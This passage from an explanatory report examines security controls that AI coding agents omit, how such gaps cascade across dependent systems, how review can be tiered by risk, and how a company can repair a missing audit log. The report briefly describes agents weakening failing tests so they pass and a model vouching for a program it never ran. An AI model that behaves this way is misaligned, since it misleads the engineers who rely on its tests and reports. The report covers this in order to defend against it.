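They propose making production access read-only by default, granting broader access only when a task needs it, and requiring separate authorisation for commands that change the database's structure. The example company can apply the same rule to agents that work on its pipeline. To test this, an engineer creates a disposable table in production and tries to delete it with each agent's credentials. The database should refuse or wait for someone else's approval. Salomon and colleagues recommend retesting every affected configuration, because a lack of further `DROP TABLE` commands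 could simply mean that no agent has needed to delete a table since.

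## How a missing control affects the systems built on it

Suppose the company skipped the reconciliation test for its audit log, and the account service went live without recording failed logins. Requirement A1 lists failed logins, but the code calls `audit` only after a password matches. The account service still works, and the harm comes from decisions that other teams make over the following months.

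The service handles 20,000 logins a day. If people mistype 3% of their passwords, the fraud detector should receive about 600 failed-login events a day. It receives three, all from a separate console for staff. The detector learns what is normal from past events, so it learns that failures are rare. Its rule for password guessing needs ten failures from one address within an hour, so it never fires.

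The security lead shows the payments team a dashboard with almost no failed logins and no suspected account takeovers for the past quarter. The team has been emailing users a code to confirm every transfer above $200, and customers complain about it. The team raises the threshold to $2,000, which is reasonable if the dashboard is right.

An attacker then tries passwords leaked from other sites, one per account, so the limit of five attempts per account doesn't stop the attack. Some of the passwords work, and the attacker can now take up to $2,000 at a time without entering a code, instead of $200. The account service's code hasn't changed since release, but the possible loss per transfer has grown tenfold because people took the absence of events to mean there were no attacks.

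### Three routes from one system to another

The first way a missing control can affect other systems is through a documented interface. The account service's documentation lists `login_failed` among its event types, and the fraud team wrote its detector from that page, but the service never emits the event. Calling a missing function would have raised an error, but an event stream is still valid when one type is missing. A false work report can mislead the team in the same way if someone copies it into the documentation. Before relying on an interface, the fraud team could ask for a real stored example of every event type.

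A missing control can also go unnoticed when tests use a mock in its place. The fraud team tested its detector with made-up `login_failed` events from a mock of the account service, and the detector handled them correctly. The account service's functional tests passed too. A single test that followed a real failed login from the account service to the detector would have exposed the gap, but there was none.

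An omission can also spread when later agents treat existing code as authoritative. Six months after release, someone asks an agent to add login by passkey, a key stored on the user's phone. The agent reads the password code, sees that it records only successful logins, and writes the new code the same way. Now neither login method records failed logins, and the omission looks like a convention. Bai and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why agents left a dangerous call in code they were repairing. The agents seemed to trust the surrounding code and edit around the call. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

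### Omissions that pass from one agent to the next

Bai and colleagues also traced how omissions move between agents that share a task. They took 150 Python tasks from two collections of security problems and ran each on seven agent frameworks. Three used a single agent, and the other four divided the work among roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer.

After discarding 20 runs without valid output, the researchers had 1,030 traces, or records of a framework's work on one task. They looked for code that passed the available functional checks but was flagged by a static scanner or a risk score. Manual review confirmed 170 of the 252 candidates as silent failures. Omissions made up 48.2% of these failures, newly introduced flaws 30.6% and inadequate defences 21.2%. A required control was entirely absent in only 22 cases, or 12.9%.

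Of the 170 failures, 115 came from the frameworks with several agents. The table shows where those first became visible.

| Origin | Failures |
|---|---|
| The plan | 31 |
| The design, mostly as a missing or weak control | 29 |
| The design, as a newly introduced flaw | 27 |
| The code, with no review afterwards | 20 |
| Other | 8 |

In one task, the planner divided a request into reading a file and formatting the response. It didn't mention restricting users to a permitted folder. The engineer followed the plan and joined the user's input to a folder path without checking the resulting path. The reviewer confirmed that the requested functions were there and approved the code. Each later agent did its job according to a plan that already lacked the control.

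In all three of the most common patterns, a reviewer failed to stop the problem. This doesn't show how often reviewers fail, because Bai and colleagues traced only failures that reached the final code. Their sample left out runs in which a reviewer caught an omission and the engineer fixed it.

The frameworks also tended to fail on the same tasks. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced silent failures with the same type of weakness, and these failures account for 107 of the 170. On four of those tasks, six of the seven frameworks produced the same type of weakness. If each framework had failed independently at the overall rate of 16.5%, the chance of even one task where six failed would have been about 2%. Some tasks were probably harder than others, and the frameworks all used GPT-4o-mini, which may also have contributed.

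The researchers chose tasks to find varied failures rather than to represent ordinary work, and the model they tested is old. The study therefore shows how omissions can survive, but not how often they do now.

### A stronger layer beside an open one

More recent models can still strengthen one layer of protection and leave another unenforced. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 353 synthetic code repositories with planted vulnerabilities, which the agents had to find and repair without knowing where they were. A repair counted only if it passed every functional and security test, and the best combination of model and agent software achieved this in 28.33% of runs. *SecProbe* describes three failures in detail.

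| What the agent strengthened | What it left open | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol kept file reads inside a permitted folder | Callers whose names began with `public-` skipped the authorisation check | An unregistered caller read a restricted file |
| Claude Opus 4.8 repaired connection and session checks | No check stopped a caller from reusing a one-time value | A request with a used value changed a setting from 22 to 99 |
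| Claude Opus 4.8 restricted what stored data could do when loaded | The limit on numbers was 2<sup>63</sup> instead of 2<sup>31</sup> | The service accepted 2<sup>40</sup> |

In each case, the repaired code still relied on a helper function that the agent hadn't corrected, and the decisive line was in that helper. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines would see better security and miss the helper.

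The agent in the second case had written a test for reuse. The test sent the same request twice, and the service refused the second one. But a different check caused that refusal, because the request referred to an outdated version of the data. When the researchers sent a request with the current version and a value that had already been used, the service accepted it.

Partial repairs were the most common failure. Of 253 unsuccessful attempts, 96 protected some of the affected functions or paths but left others exposed. Of 100 patches that passed the tests, an expert judged eight incomplete. There may have been more, because the paper describes expert review only for patches on which two model judges disagreed. An AI model wrote the repositories, and the flaws were deliberate, so these figures don't estimate how often agents leave gaps in ordinary software.

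### Two illustrations with made-up numbers

Companies use several layers of protection so that one missing control doesn't leave them exposed. This helps less when the layers tend to go missing together.

Suppose an attack succeeds only if three layers are all absent, and each is absent with probability 0.1. If the absences are independent, the probability that all three are missing is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

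Now suppose 30% of absences have a shared cause, such as a template that lacks all three controls. The beta-factor model from reliability engineering splits each layer's probability into a shared part, which removes every layer at once, and an independent part. Here the shared part is 0.03 and the independent part is 0.07, which gives approximately:

0.03 + 0.07<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.03

The shared cause makes a complete gap about 30 times as likely. Adding a fourth layer from the same template would barely change the result, because the shared part stays at 0.03. Reducing the shared fraction from 30% to 5% would lower the total to about 0.006. A company might do this by having a different team build one layer, or by enforcing that layer in the platform. Using a different agent framework with the same model and prompt may not be enough, given how often the frameworks failed together in Bai and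 colleagues' study. The calculation may overstate the risk because it assumes a shared cause removes all three layers, while a real one may remove only two.

The other illustration concerns checks. Suppose an agent omits a control with probability 0.3, and the code then goes through three checks that each catch half of all omissions. If the checks are independent, the probability that the omission exists and survives is:

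0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375

If the second and third checks only repeat the first, they catch nothing new:

0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

This is four times as high, although the company has paid for three checks in both cases. It could happen if a reviewing model reads the agent's tests and a person then reads only the model's summary. Real checks probably fall somewhere in between. If the second and third checks each catch 20% of what reaches them, the result is 0.096.

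### One gap in 170 applications

Lovable sells a tool that builds websites from plain-language descriptions. Many of these sites store their data with Supabase, a database company, and visitors' browsers query the database directly with a key that is public by design. Row-level security protects the data with rules about who can read or change each row. A site without these rules works normally, but anyone who edits the browser's request may be able to download a whole table.

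In March 2025, two employees of Replit, a Lovable competitor, scanned 1,645 sites from Lovable's showcase. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that 170 of them (10.3%) had at least one database address with inadequate rules. Some had no rules and others had wrong ones, so the group includes both silent omissions and incomplete controls. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys. The scan covered only homepages, so more of the sites may have been vulnerable.

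Linkable, one of the sites, charged a fee through the payment company Stripe and recorded the result in its database. Its payment check was sound only if outsiders couldn't write to the table holding those records. In May, Palmer added a record with the payment status already set to "paid", which bypassed Stripe.

The projects' shared design is better evidence that the missing rules had a common cause than the number of affected sites. Palmer's disclosure to Lovable explains that generated projects could have weak rules by default unless the user asked for stricter ones. The number of sites doesn't establish a common cause, because 1,645 unrelated developers who each forgot the rules 10% of the time would produce about the same count. The same script found the problem on all 170 sites, and an attacker could have used a similar one. But Palmer's first email also suggested that many users didn't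 understand the database's security settings.

Lovable disputes that this was a vulnerability in its product. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of the case, notes the company's position that each customer is responsible for protecting their application's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a Spanish copy of the record updated in April 2026, still lists the dispute and rates the severity 9.3 out of 10.

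But Lovable had also encouraged customers to rely on it. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Lovable had described sites built with its tool as "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". In the same thread, Lovable acknowledged that a badly configured database could expose data and suggested a human security review for sensitive data. It then added a security scanner, but according to Palmer the scanner checked only whether a rule existed, so a site with a useless rule would have passed. Palmer's employer had a commercial interest in the findings, but according to Albergotti, another engineer also reported finding home addresses and API keys on several Lovable sites within 47 minutes.

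Other defaults can have similarly wide effects. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that some app-building tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting. A security company found 380,000 public assets built with four such tools. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data, though many of the others may have been public on purpose.

### A cascade from one empty record

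The Lovable scan counted exposed sites but didn't trace the effects through other systems. The AWS outage of October 2025 is a much better documented cascade, although Hall (2026) points out in *AI code quality* that its published cause was an automation defect, not AI-written code. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how one missing record disrupted a large part of its Northern Virginia region.

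Other systems find DynamoDB, an AWS database service, through a DNS record that translates its name into network addresses. Three programs kept that record up to date so that one could fail without harm. One of them ran unusually slowly and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one, because it had checked that its set was newer only once, before the delay. Another program then deleted the old set during a routine clean-up, which left the record empty. Having three programs did not protect AWS against two of them interfering with each other.

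| What failed | Period, Pacific time | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New connections to DynamoDB | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | The record was empty |
| Launches of new virtual servers | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm | The launch system needed DynamoDB, and the backlog overwhelmed it after DynamoDB returned |
| Some load balancers, which spread traffic across servers | 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Health checks tested new servers before their network settings arrived, and healthy capacity went out of service |
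| Some clusters of Redshift, a data warehouse | Until 4:05 am the next day | They were waiting for replacement servers |

Engineers restored the record at 2:25 am, 2 hours and 37 minutes after it became empty, but the whole event lasted about 14.5 hours. The load balancers began to fail three hours after the record was back. Restoring the record did not end the event because the dependent systems had built up problems of their own.

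Some dependent systems failed because their designers made a wrong assumption. AWS's Support Center could bypass its account-information system if that system stopped responding, but during the outage the system returned invalid data instead, and the Support Center locked out legitimate users. Redshift customers in every region temporarily lost one way of running queries because Redshift depended on a login service in Northern Virginia.

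Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy during the cascade. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could keep using those copies, although updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed.

In this case, connections failed at once, and engineers found the cause in 50 minutes. A silent omission, such as missing failed-login events, raises no such errors, so its effects could build up for months before anyone starts looking.

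### Whether omissions compound

These cases suggest that errors in agent-written code can compound, with each omission leading to more omissions or greater harm, but they don't always do so.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) offers weak evidence that missing controls don't multiply faster than the code as a codebase grows. It analysed 1,186 vulnerabilities in applications built largely by prompting AI. The largest applications averaged 12.38 vulnerabilities each and the smallest 2.13, but the largest had fewer per 1,000 lines of code (0.22, compared with 0.85 in the smallest). If agents kept copying earlier omissions into new code, we might expect this density to rise with size. However, the study compared different applications instead of following the same ones as they grew, and the larger ones may have had more experienced developers. It also counted all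 kinds of vulnerability, not just missing controls.

Redundancy can stop an omission from spreading if the second layer doesn't rely on the first. In the running example, the emailed code protected transfers above $200 whether or not the account service recorded failed logins. That changed when the payments team set the threshold using the dashboard, which depended on the missing events.

Detecting a missing control early can also stop its effects from spreading. The fraud team expects about 600 failed logins a day, so it could have set an alarm for any day with fewer than 100. The alarm would have gone off on the first day, long before the payments team changed its threshold.

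Direct measurements from production appear to be scarce, so there is no good basis yet for estimating how often a missing control in one live service leads to harm in another. Bai and colleagues searched seven digital libraries and found no earlier work that traced insecure but test-passing patches through the roles of an agent pipeline. Their study and that of Luo and colleagues both end with the finished patch.

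### Listing dependents and their assumptions

A company can still work out which of its systems a missing control would affect. The requirement list has a column for who relies on each control, but the entry for A1 lists only the fraud detector and the auditor. Payments also relied on A1, through the detector and the dashboard. An engineer can find such indirect connections as follows.

1. List the direct dependents from records instead of memory. Include every service that accepts the account service's tokens, every credential that can read its data or events, and every report that uses its numbers.
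2. Ask who uses each dependent's output, and continue until the chain reaches a decision about money, access or users' data.
3. Have each owner complete the sentence "This works only if...". The answer should describe something that a test could show to be false.
4. Ask what the dependent does if its input is missing, and what it does if the input is wrong but looks valid. AWS's Support Center had an answer only for the first case.
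5. Match each assumption to a requirement. If there is none, add one or tell the owner not to rely on the assumption.
6. Break the assumption in a test environment and see whether the dependent system or its owner notices.
7. Record which model, prompt and template produced each control, so that people can see which layers might share a cause.

Part of the result could look like this:

| Dependent | "This works only if..." | Requirement | How to notice if it's false |
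|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detector | every failed login creates an event | A1 | Alarm below 100 failed logins a day |
| Security dashboard | the detector recognises password guessing | None | Simulate an attack each month and look for it on the dashboard |
| Transfer threshold | the dashboard shows account takeovers | None | Repeat the simulation before changing the threshold |
| Payments service | a token stops working at logout | C3 | Try to pay with a logged-out token every night |
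| Auditor | nobody can edit stored events | None | Try to delete an event with the service's credential |

The transfer threshold is easy to leave out of the table because it is a number people chose, not a program that reads the account service's data. Before relaxing a check because another system's figures look good, a team should add a row for that decision and run the test in the last column.

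## Deciding who reviews the code and what may ship

The five-step check, the removal tests and the table of dependents take people's time, and coding agents can produce changes faster than people can check them. A company therefore has to decide which changes get a full check, who approves them and what stops a release.

### What happened when one company doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. A stricter estimate of the increase, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month,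 is 1.46 times.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
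| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If these shares and the 3.1-fold growth start from the same months, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The merge rate fell by six points, though He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects and incidents.

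Revert rates are especially weak evidence about omissions that cause no visible failure, because people revert a change after they notice a fault. If every new feature at this company had lacked a required audit event, the revert rate could have been the same. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, since lenient or automated reviewers may approve more changes.

The company had no limit on its AI budget and many new repositories, so its results may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference across 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. But people were leaving fewer comments per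 thousand lines over time.

Developers also report that they can't keep up with AI-written code, though the surveys come from companies that sell tools to address the problem. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* reports that AI writes 65% of committed code and that 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough. In Sonar's previous survey, 61% of developers agreed that AI code often looks correct but isn't reliable, according to ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*. A survey for the debugging company Undo found that the main bottleneck had moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining code, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

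### Why reviewers miss code that isn't there

A reviewer usually reads a diff, which lists the lines that a change adds or removes. Suppose an agent adds a way to change an email address:

```diff
+ def change_email(request):
+     user = verify_token(request)
+     save_email(user.id, request.body["email"])
+     return ok()
```

An AI-written function can be correct on every line and still create no audit event. It may also lack a rate limit, and the diff won't show this if the company attaches its limiters in a separate file that the agent didn't edit. The reviewer will notice either omission only by remembering the requirement and checking for it.

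*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether instructions help reviewers find security flaws. Each of the 150 participants, most of them professional developers, received a 160-line Java change for registering users and one of four sets of instructions. The change contained two flaws. It wrote the user's plain-text password to a log if a database query failed, and it hashed passwords with MD5, which is too weak.

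| Instructions | Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Focus on security | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Focus on security, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Focus on security, with a 7-item checklist for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The paper gives the last figure as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%. It also reports an eightfold increase in the probability of finding a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. Asking for a security review roughly tripled the share of people who found the weak hash. Neither checklist added a significant improvement, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

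Both flaws were in lines the participants could see, so the experiment doesn't show how often reviewers notice a missing control. They may notice one less often than a visible flaw, because they can easily assume the control is somewhere else. One participant who missed the weak hash explained, "I was expecting that this could be configured in another part of the software."

The requirement list, which shows reviewers what should exist, is therefore worth keeping despite the checklist result. For each relevant row, the reviewer can write down the line of code that meets the requirement. In the email example, the row for audit events (A1) would stay empty. But even people looking for security problems missed the password in the log more than half the time, so important controls also need tests on the running service.

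### Three tiers of review

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review. The example company already requires a second person to approve every release (D1), so it can instead decide what that person must see. It could sort code into tiers with three questions:

| Question | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What harm could a missing control cause? | Annoyance | A short outage or an unexpected bill | Lost money, or access to users' accounts or data |
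| Can the company undo the harm? | Yes, by rolling back | Yes, with some repair work | No |
| How many other systems rely on this code? | None | One | Two or more |

The highest answer decides the tier, because an average could hide a serious problem. For example, a missing audit event may cause no immediate harm, but nobody can recreate it later.

The security dashboard belongs in tier 3 because the payments team used it to set the threshold for confirming transfers, so an error in it can cost users money. A reviewer who answers the questions quickly might place it lower, because it only displays numbers and the company can easily correct it.

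| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Wording and layout of the profile page | Language preferences, the cap on total reset emails | Passwords, tokens, keys, ownership checks, audit events, login and reset-code limits, the pipeline, the payments service, the fraud detector, the dashboard |
| Evidence | Tests and scans pass | The same, plus a request that each affected control must refuse or record | The same, plus the rest of the five-step check and a test of each dependent system's assumptions |
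| Who signs | Any second developer | A second developer who maintains this code | A second developer who maintains this code and knows its security requirements, plus the owner of a dependent system |
| What blocks release | A failed test or scan | The same, or a requirement without evidence | The same, or a removal test that nothing catches, an unapproved decision to fail open, or no qualified reviewer |

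A script should assign each change a tier based on the files the change touches, because an agent that chose its own tier would be choosing how closely people check its work. Unclassified files start in tier 3. Otherwise, an agent could put a new login route in a new file and get the lightest review. The script and its settings are also in tier 3.

Some projects already seem to sort changes by risk. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at open-source projects that merge some pull requests without review. Among agents' pull requests, 69% of test changes, 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes were merged without review. The rates for humans' pull requests varied much less, from 8% to 14%.

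Treating test changes as harmless is risky, though. Ning and colleagues found that an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it. If the test checks that expired tokens are rejected, the weaker version could let through a later change that omits the expiry check. A test should therefore be in the same tier as the control it protects.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

One objection to checking every change is that a company will lose the time it saved by using agents. Suppose agents write 100 changes a month and save three hours on each, or 300 hours in total. If each change gets a four-hour check, the checks take 400 hours, and the company loses 100 hours a month overall.

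Now suppose 60 changes are in tier 1, 25 in tier 2 and 15 in tier 3, and they take 15 minutes, one hour and four hours each to check. The total is:

60 × 0.25 + 25 × 1 + 15 × 4 = 100 hours

The company keeps 200 of the 300 hours. These numbers are invented, and a company whose changes are mostly in tier 3 would save much less. In this example, checking each tier 3 change takes an hour more than the agent saved. But human-written code in tier 3 needs the same checks, so the checking time isn't due only to using an agent. Engineers can also automate many of the tests and rerun them on later changes.

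Surveys suggest that checking and fixing code already use up much of the time AI saves in writing it. In CloudBees' *AI coding tools speed up development but fail to cut costs* (2026), 34% of 450 European IT leaders said that each hour saved on writing code required at least another hour of reviewing, testing or fixing. Gupta (2026) describes an Atlassian survey in *AI Coding Tools Speed Up Work But Fuel 'Performative Productivity' Crisis*. In that survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% in 2025 to 25% in 2026, although 87% said it helped them ship faster. Undo's co-founder Law reports in *Why coding agents aren’t delivering the promised gains for engineering* that 79% of engineering leaders have not seen faster release cycles.

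The surveys make the objection hard to dismiss, even though all three companies sell development tools and the respondents estimated their own savings. The company that He and colleagues studied increased its output while reducing the share of changes that people reviewed, so its experience doesn't show that a company can double output and keep the same level of human checking.

Skipping checks also creates work later. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* (2026) reports on a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Reliability and DevOps engineers said they lost up to a third of their week to fixing and rewriting AI code that had reached production unchecked. Many companies don't budget for such work. In the CloudBees survey, 51% set aside nothing for failed builds, incidents or rollbacks.

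### A second model, a person or both

A second model can read every change at any hour and costs far less than an engineer's time, but many companies don't use an independent one. In a survey sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Only 14% had clear standards for reviewing AI code and applied them consistently.

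A model's approval can also make people less careful. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* describes a survey by the testing company TestMu AI, in which 29% of teams that used one model to judge another's code shipped code they didn't understand, compared with 15% of other teams. The judging model may not have caused the difference, because teams with more AI code than they can read may be more likely to use one.

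A person can ask the fraud team what it needs and take responsibility for the decision, but may approve without looking closely when busy. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month while roughly doubling the number of approvals without comment.

For tier 3, it makes sense to use both a model and a person. The model cites the code for each row of the requirement list. The person first notes which controls the change should contain, then opens the model's report and checks the cited code instead of relying on the summary. For tier 2, the model can do most of the reading, and the person can concentrate on rows without evidence.

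### Senior engineers and code owners

Some companies may want senior engineers to approve all AI-assisted changes. Futurism's *A Grim Truth Is Emerging in Employers' AI Experiments* reports that Amazon introduced this rule for junior and mid-level engineers, which Amazon denies. The rule would be easy to explain, but it could send every wording change to senior engineers, who already have the least time.

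Experience alone may not help much either. The study by Braz and colleagues found that years of professional experience did not significantly predict whether someone found either flaw, after accounting for other factors such as the instructions. The sample was small, so experience could still matter. A senior engineer who looks only for clean code may overlook a missing control that a less experienced colleague finds with the requirement list.

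Knowing the code and being responsible for it may matter more. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5% of the open-source pull requests people wrote with AI came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Contributors with little ownership got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, though some of their changes may have been simpler.

Pull requests opened by agents can lack an owner. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports data from LinearB, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity. In that data, agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes, and it was often unclear who was responsible for them. The example company should name an owner for each tier 3 file before an agent edits it. If the owner is away and nobody else is qualified, the company should delay the release.

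### Using an existing library or service

Most of the account service is in tier 3, so the company should consider having the agent write less of it. An established library can hash passwords, and a managed login service can also store them, issue tokens and support a second factor. Many others use the same code, so somebody is more likely to have already found its faults.

The company still has to check how it uses the service, because some Lovable sites exposed data despite using a managed database. The example company would have to test its token lifetime, login limits and audit settings, and whether logging out invalidates a token. It would also depend on the provider during an outage.

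| Part of the account service | Sensible choice | What the company still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Password hashing | Library | Every route that sets a password calls it |
| Login and tokens | Managed service, if it meets C3 and C6 | Settings, expiry and logout |
| Profile ownership | Company's own code | Every route refuses other users |
| Audit events | Company's own code, with managed storage | Every required event arrives |

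A company that buys a login service still needs the ownership check and audit events, because they depend on its own rules. A small internal tool may not justify the cost of a managed service, but writing a new password-hashing function would rarely make sense even for that tool.

### Whether newer models will make the checks unnecessary

Another objection is that the company is designing a costly process for a temporary problem. Newer models do add more controls in some tests, as Opus 5 did in the Vanta study.

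Progress is uneven, however. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* that the security company Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year and saw no improvement in the overall pass rate. The best models may have improved even if the overall rate did not, and Veracode has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security testing. But Santos de Moura and colleagues found that code from newer models was still just as vulnerable to log injection. A company also can't rely on a strong model to report the gaps in its own work, since GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final program it had never run.

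Better models may not reduce total omissions if companies use them to write more code. If the omission rate per change halves while the number of changes grows 3.1-fold, the total rises by 55%. A model also has no access to unwritten requirements, such as the fraud detector's need for failed-login events, though a more capable agent might request this information.

The company can use its own results to decide when to relax a check. Suppose the full check finds no missing controls in 100 tier 3 changes in a row. By the same calculation as for lost audit events, probably fewer than 3% of tier 3 changes have an omission that the check can detect. At 15 tier 3 changes a month, collecting that evidence takes almost seven months. By then the company may have switched to a newer model, and the old results would be only a rough guide to the new one.

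## Repairing a missing control found after release

Even a strict review will miss some omissions, so a company needs a plan for repairing those it finds in production. Suppose an agent reorganised the account service's code and dropped the call that sends audit events. The company released that version early on 1 July 2026. Nobody had set up an alarm for missing events, so the company noticed only on the morning of 29 September, when an investigator looked for a password change and found that the store had received nothing for 90 days.

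An engineer could restore the call in minutes, but it would only record events from then on. The company would still not know what happened during those 90 days, which credentials to replace or which decisions had relied on the missing events.

### The repair in seven steps

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, set out NIST's current advice, also known as SP 800-61 Revision 3. They leave out detailed instructions because techniques change too often and vary too much between organisations. For a missing control, a company could turn their advice into seven steps:

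1. Contain the exposure, and save any records that are about to expire.
2. Establish when the control was last known to work.
3. List the dependents that relied on it, and what each decided in the meantime.
4. Replace credentials that may have been exposed.
5. Add the control, with a removal test.
6. Search for the same omission elsewhere.
7. Correct reports and decisions that assumed the control existed.

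Containment limits the harm while the team works on a proper repair. The right measure depends on the control:

| Missing control | Possible containment |
|---|---|
| Ownership check | Turn off profile editing |
| Token revocation | Replace the signing key, which logs everyone out |
| Audit events | Record more detail at the gateway, and require an emailed code for smaller transfers |
| Rate limit | Set a temporary limit at the gateway |
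| Release approval | Stop all releases except the repair |

Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long each measure should last, such as hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one. Without an end date, a temporary gateway limit could become the only limit, with nobody responsible for it.

The example company's gateway deletes its records after 30 days, so the team should first stop the deletion and copy the records. Waiting a week would lose another seven days of evidence.

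For step 2, the engineer looks for the last evidence that the control worked, such as a stored event or a passing test that used the real event store. Here, the last event arrived minutes before the release on 1 July. Without such evidence, the team would have to assume that the control had never worked. An engineer can also run a test for the control on older versions of the code. If the control disappeared only once, repeatedly testing the middle version of the remaining range finds the change among 200 versions in at most eight tests. This search won't detect a change to a gateway or cloud setting unless the company keeps those settings with the code.

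Step 3 can start from the table of dependents and their assumptions. Its owners add what they did during the 90 days, such as raising the threshold for confirming transfers.

Step 4 comes after containment because an attacker who still has access could copy the new credentials too. The company also has to revoke the old ones. A missing audit log makes credential theft harder to rule out, though it doesn't itself expose credentials. Replacing the signing key takes little effort and only requires users to log in again. Making every user choose a new password is more disruptive, so the company might require it only for accounts with suspicious activity.

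In step 5, the engineer restores the audit call, confirms that a real event reaches the store, and runs a removal test on the call. Nelson and colleagues also recommend fixing the root cause before a system returns to production. Part of the cause here is that the test suite passed without the audit call.

In step 6, the engineer checks other code that could share the cause, including services built from the same template and other changes from the same agent session. A text search is a quick way to start, but the engineer should also trigger the events in each service. Nelson and colleagues warn that a team that searches superficially may underestimate an incident and let it continue elsewhere unnoticed.

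Step 7 is easy to forget once the service works again. The payments team reconsiders its threshold, and the auditor learns that the access records for July to September are incomplete. The fraud team removes the 90 days from its detector's training data so that the detector doesn't learn to treat the absence of those events as normal.

### Moltbook's repair

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had to close the same kind of gap several times in one night. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found the site's Supabase key in code sent to every visitor's browser. The database lacked row-level security, as did some of the Lovable sites, so anyone with the key could read and change the production data.

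The database held about 1.5 million API tokens, each of which gave full control of an agent's account. It also exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working credentials for other companies' services, such as OpenAI API keys. The repair took just under three hours from Wiz's report:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2026, 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing protection |
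| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that anyone can still edit posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the editing |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more exposed tables, one with about 29,000 email addresses |
| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

That is a fast response, but after the first fix, private messages stayed open for another 44 minutes and the last tables for another 91. Supabase uses PostgreSQL, which can list every table in the public schema that has row-level security turned off:

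```sql
SELECT tablename FROM pg_tables
WHERE schemaname = 'public' AND NOT rowsecurity;
```

Running this query after the first report might have revealed the remaining tables at once. Like Lovable's scanner, it would miss a table with useless rules, so an engineer would still have to try reading from and writing to each table as an outsider. Testing both reading and writing matters because everyone should be able to read a table of public posts, but only authorized users should be able to edit it.

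Securing the tables did not invalidate tokens that someone had already copied, and Wiz doesn't report whether Moltbook replaced them. Only the owners of the OpenAI keys in the messages could replace those keys, and they first had to learn of the exposure. Wiz also points out that the write access casts doubt on the posts, votes and scores from the whole period. Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, had found the same gap independently, so others could have found it too.

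The site's founder, Matt Schlicht, had posted that he hadn't written any of its code and that AI had made his vision for the technical architecture a reality, according to Wiz and, in slightly different words, SecurityBrief Asia. A coding agent therefore probably set up the database without the protection, but Wiz doesn't publish the prompts or sessions, so we can't tell whether the agent forgot the protection, left it for Schlicht to turn on or followed an instruction. Wiz, which sells tools for finding such gaps, traces the problem to a single configuration setting.

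### What other records can show about the 90 days

The account service never created the missing audit events, so no repair can recover them. Other systems may have recorded traces of the same actions, though, and Nelson and colleagues recommend combining information from several sources. The example company has four:

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show | Period available |
|---|---|---|---|
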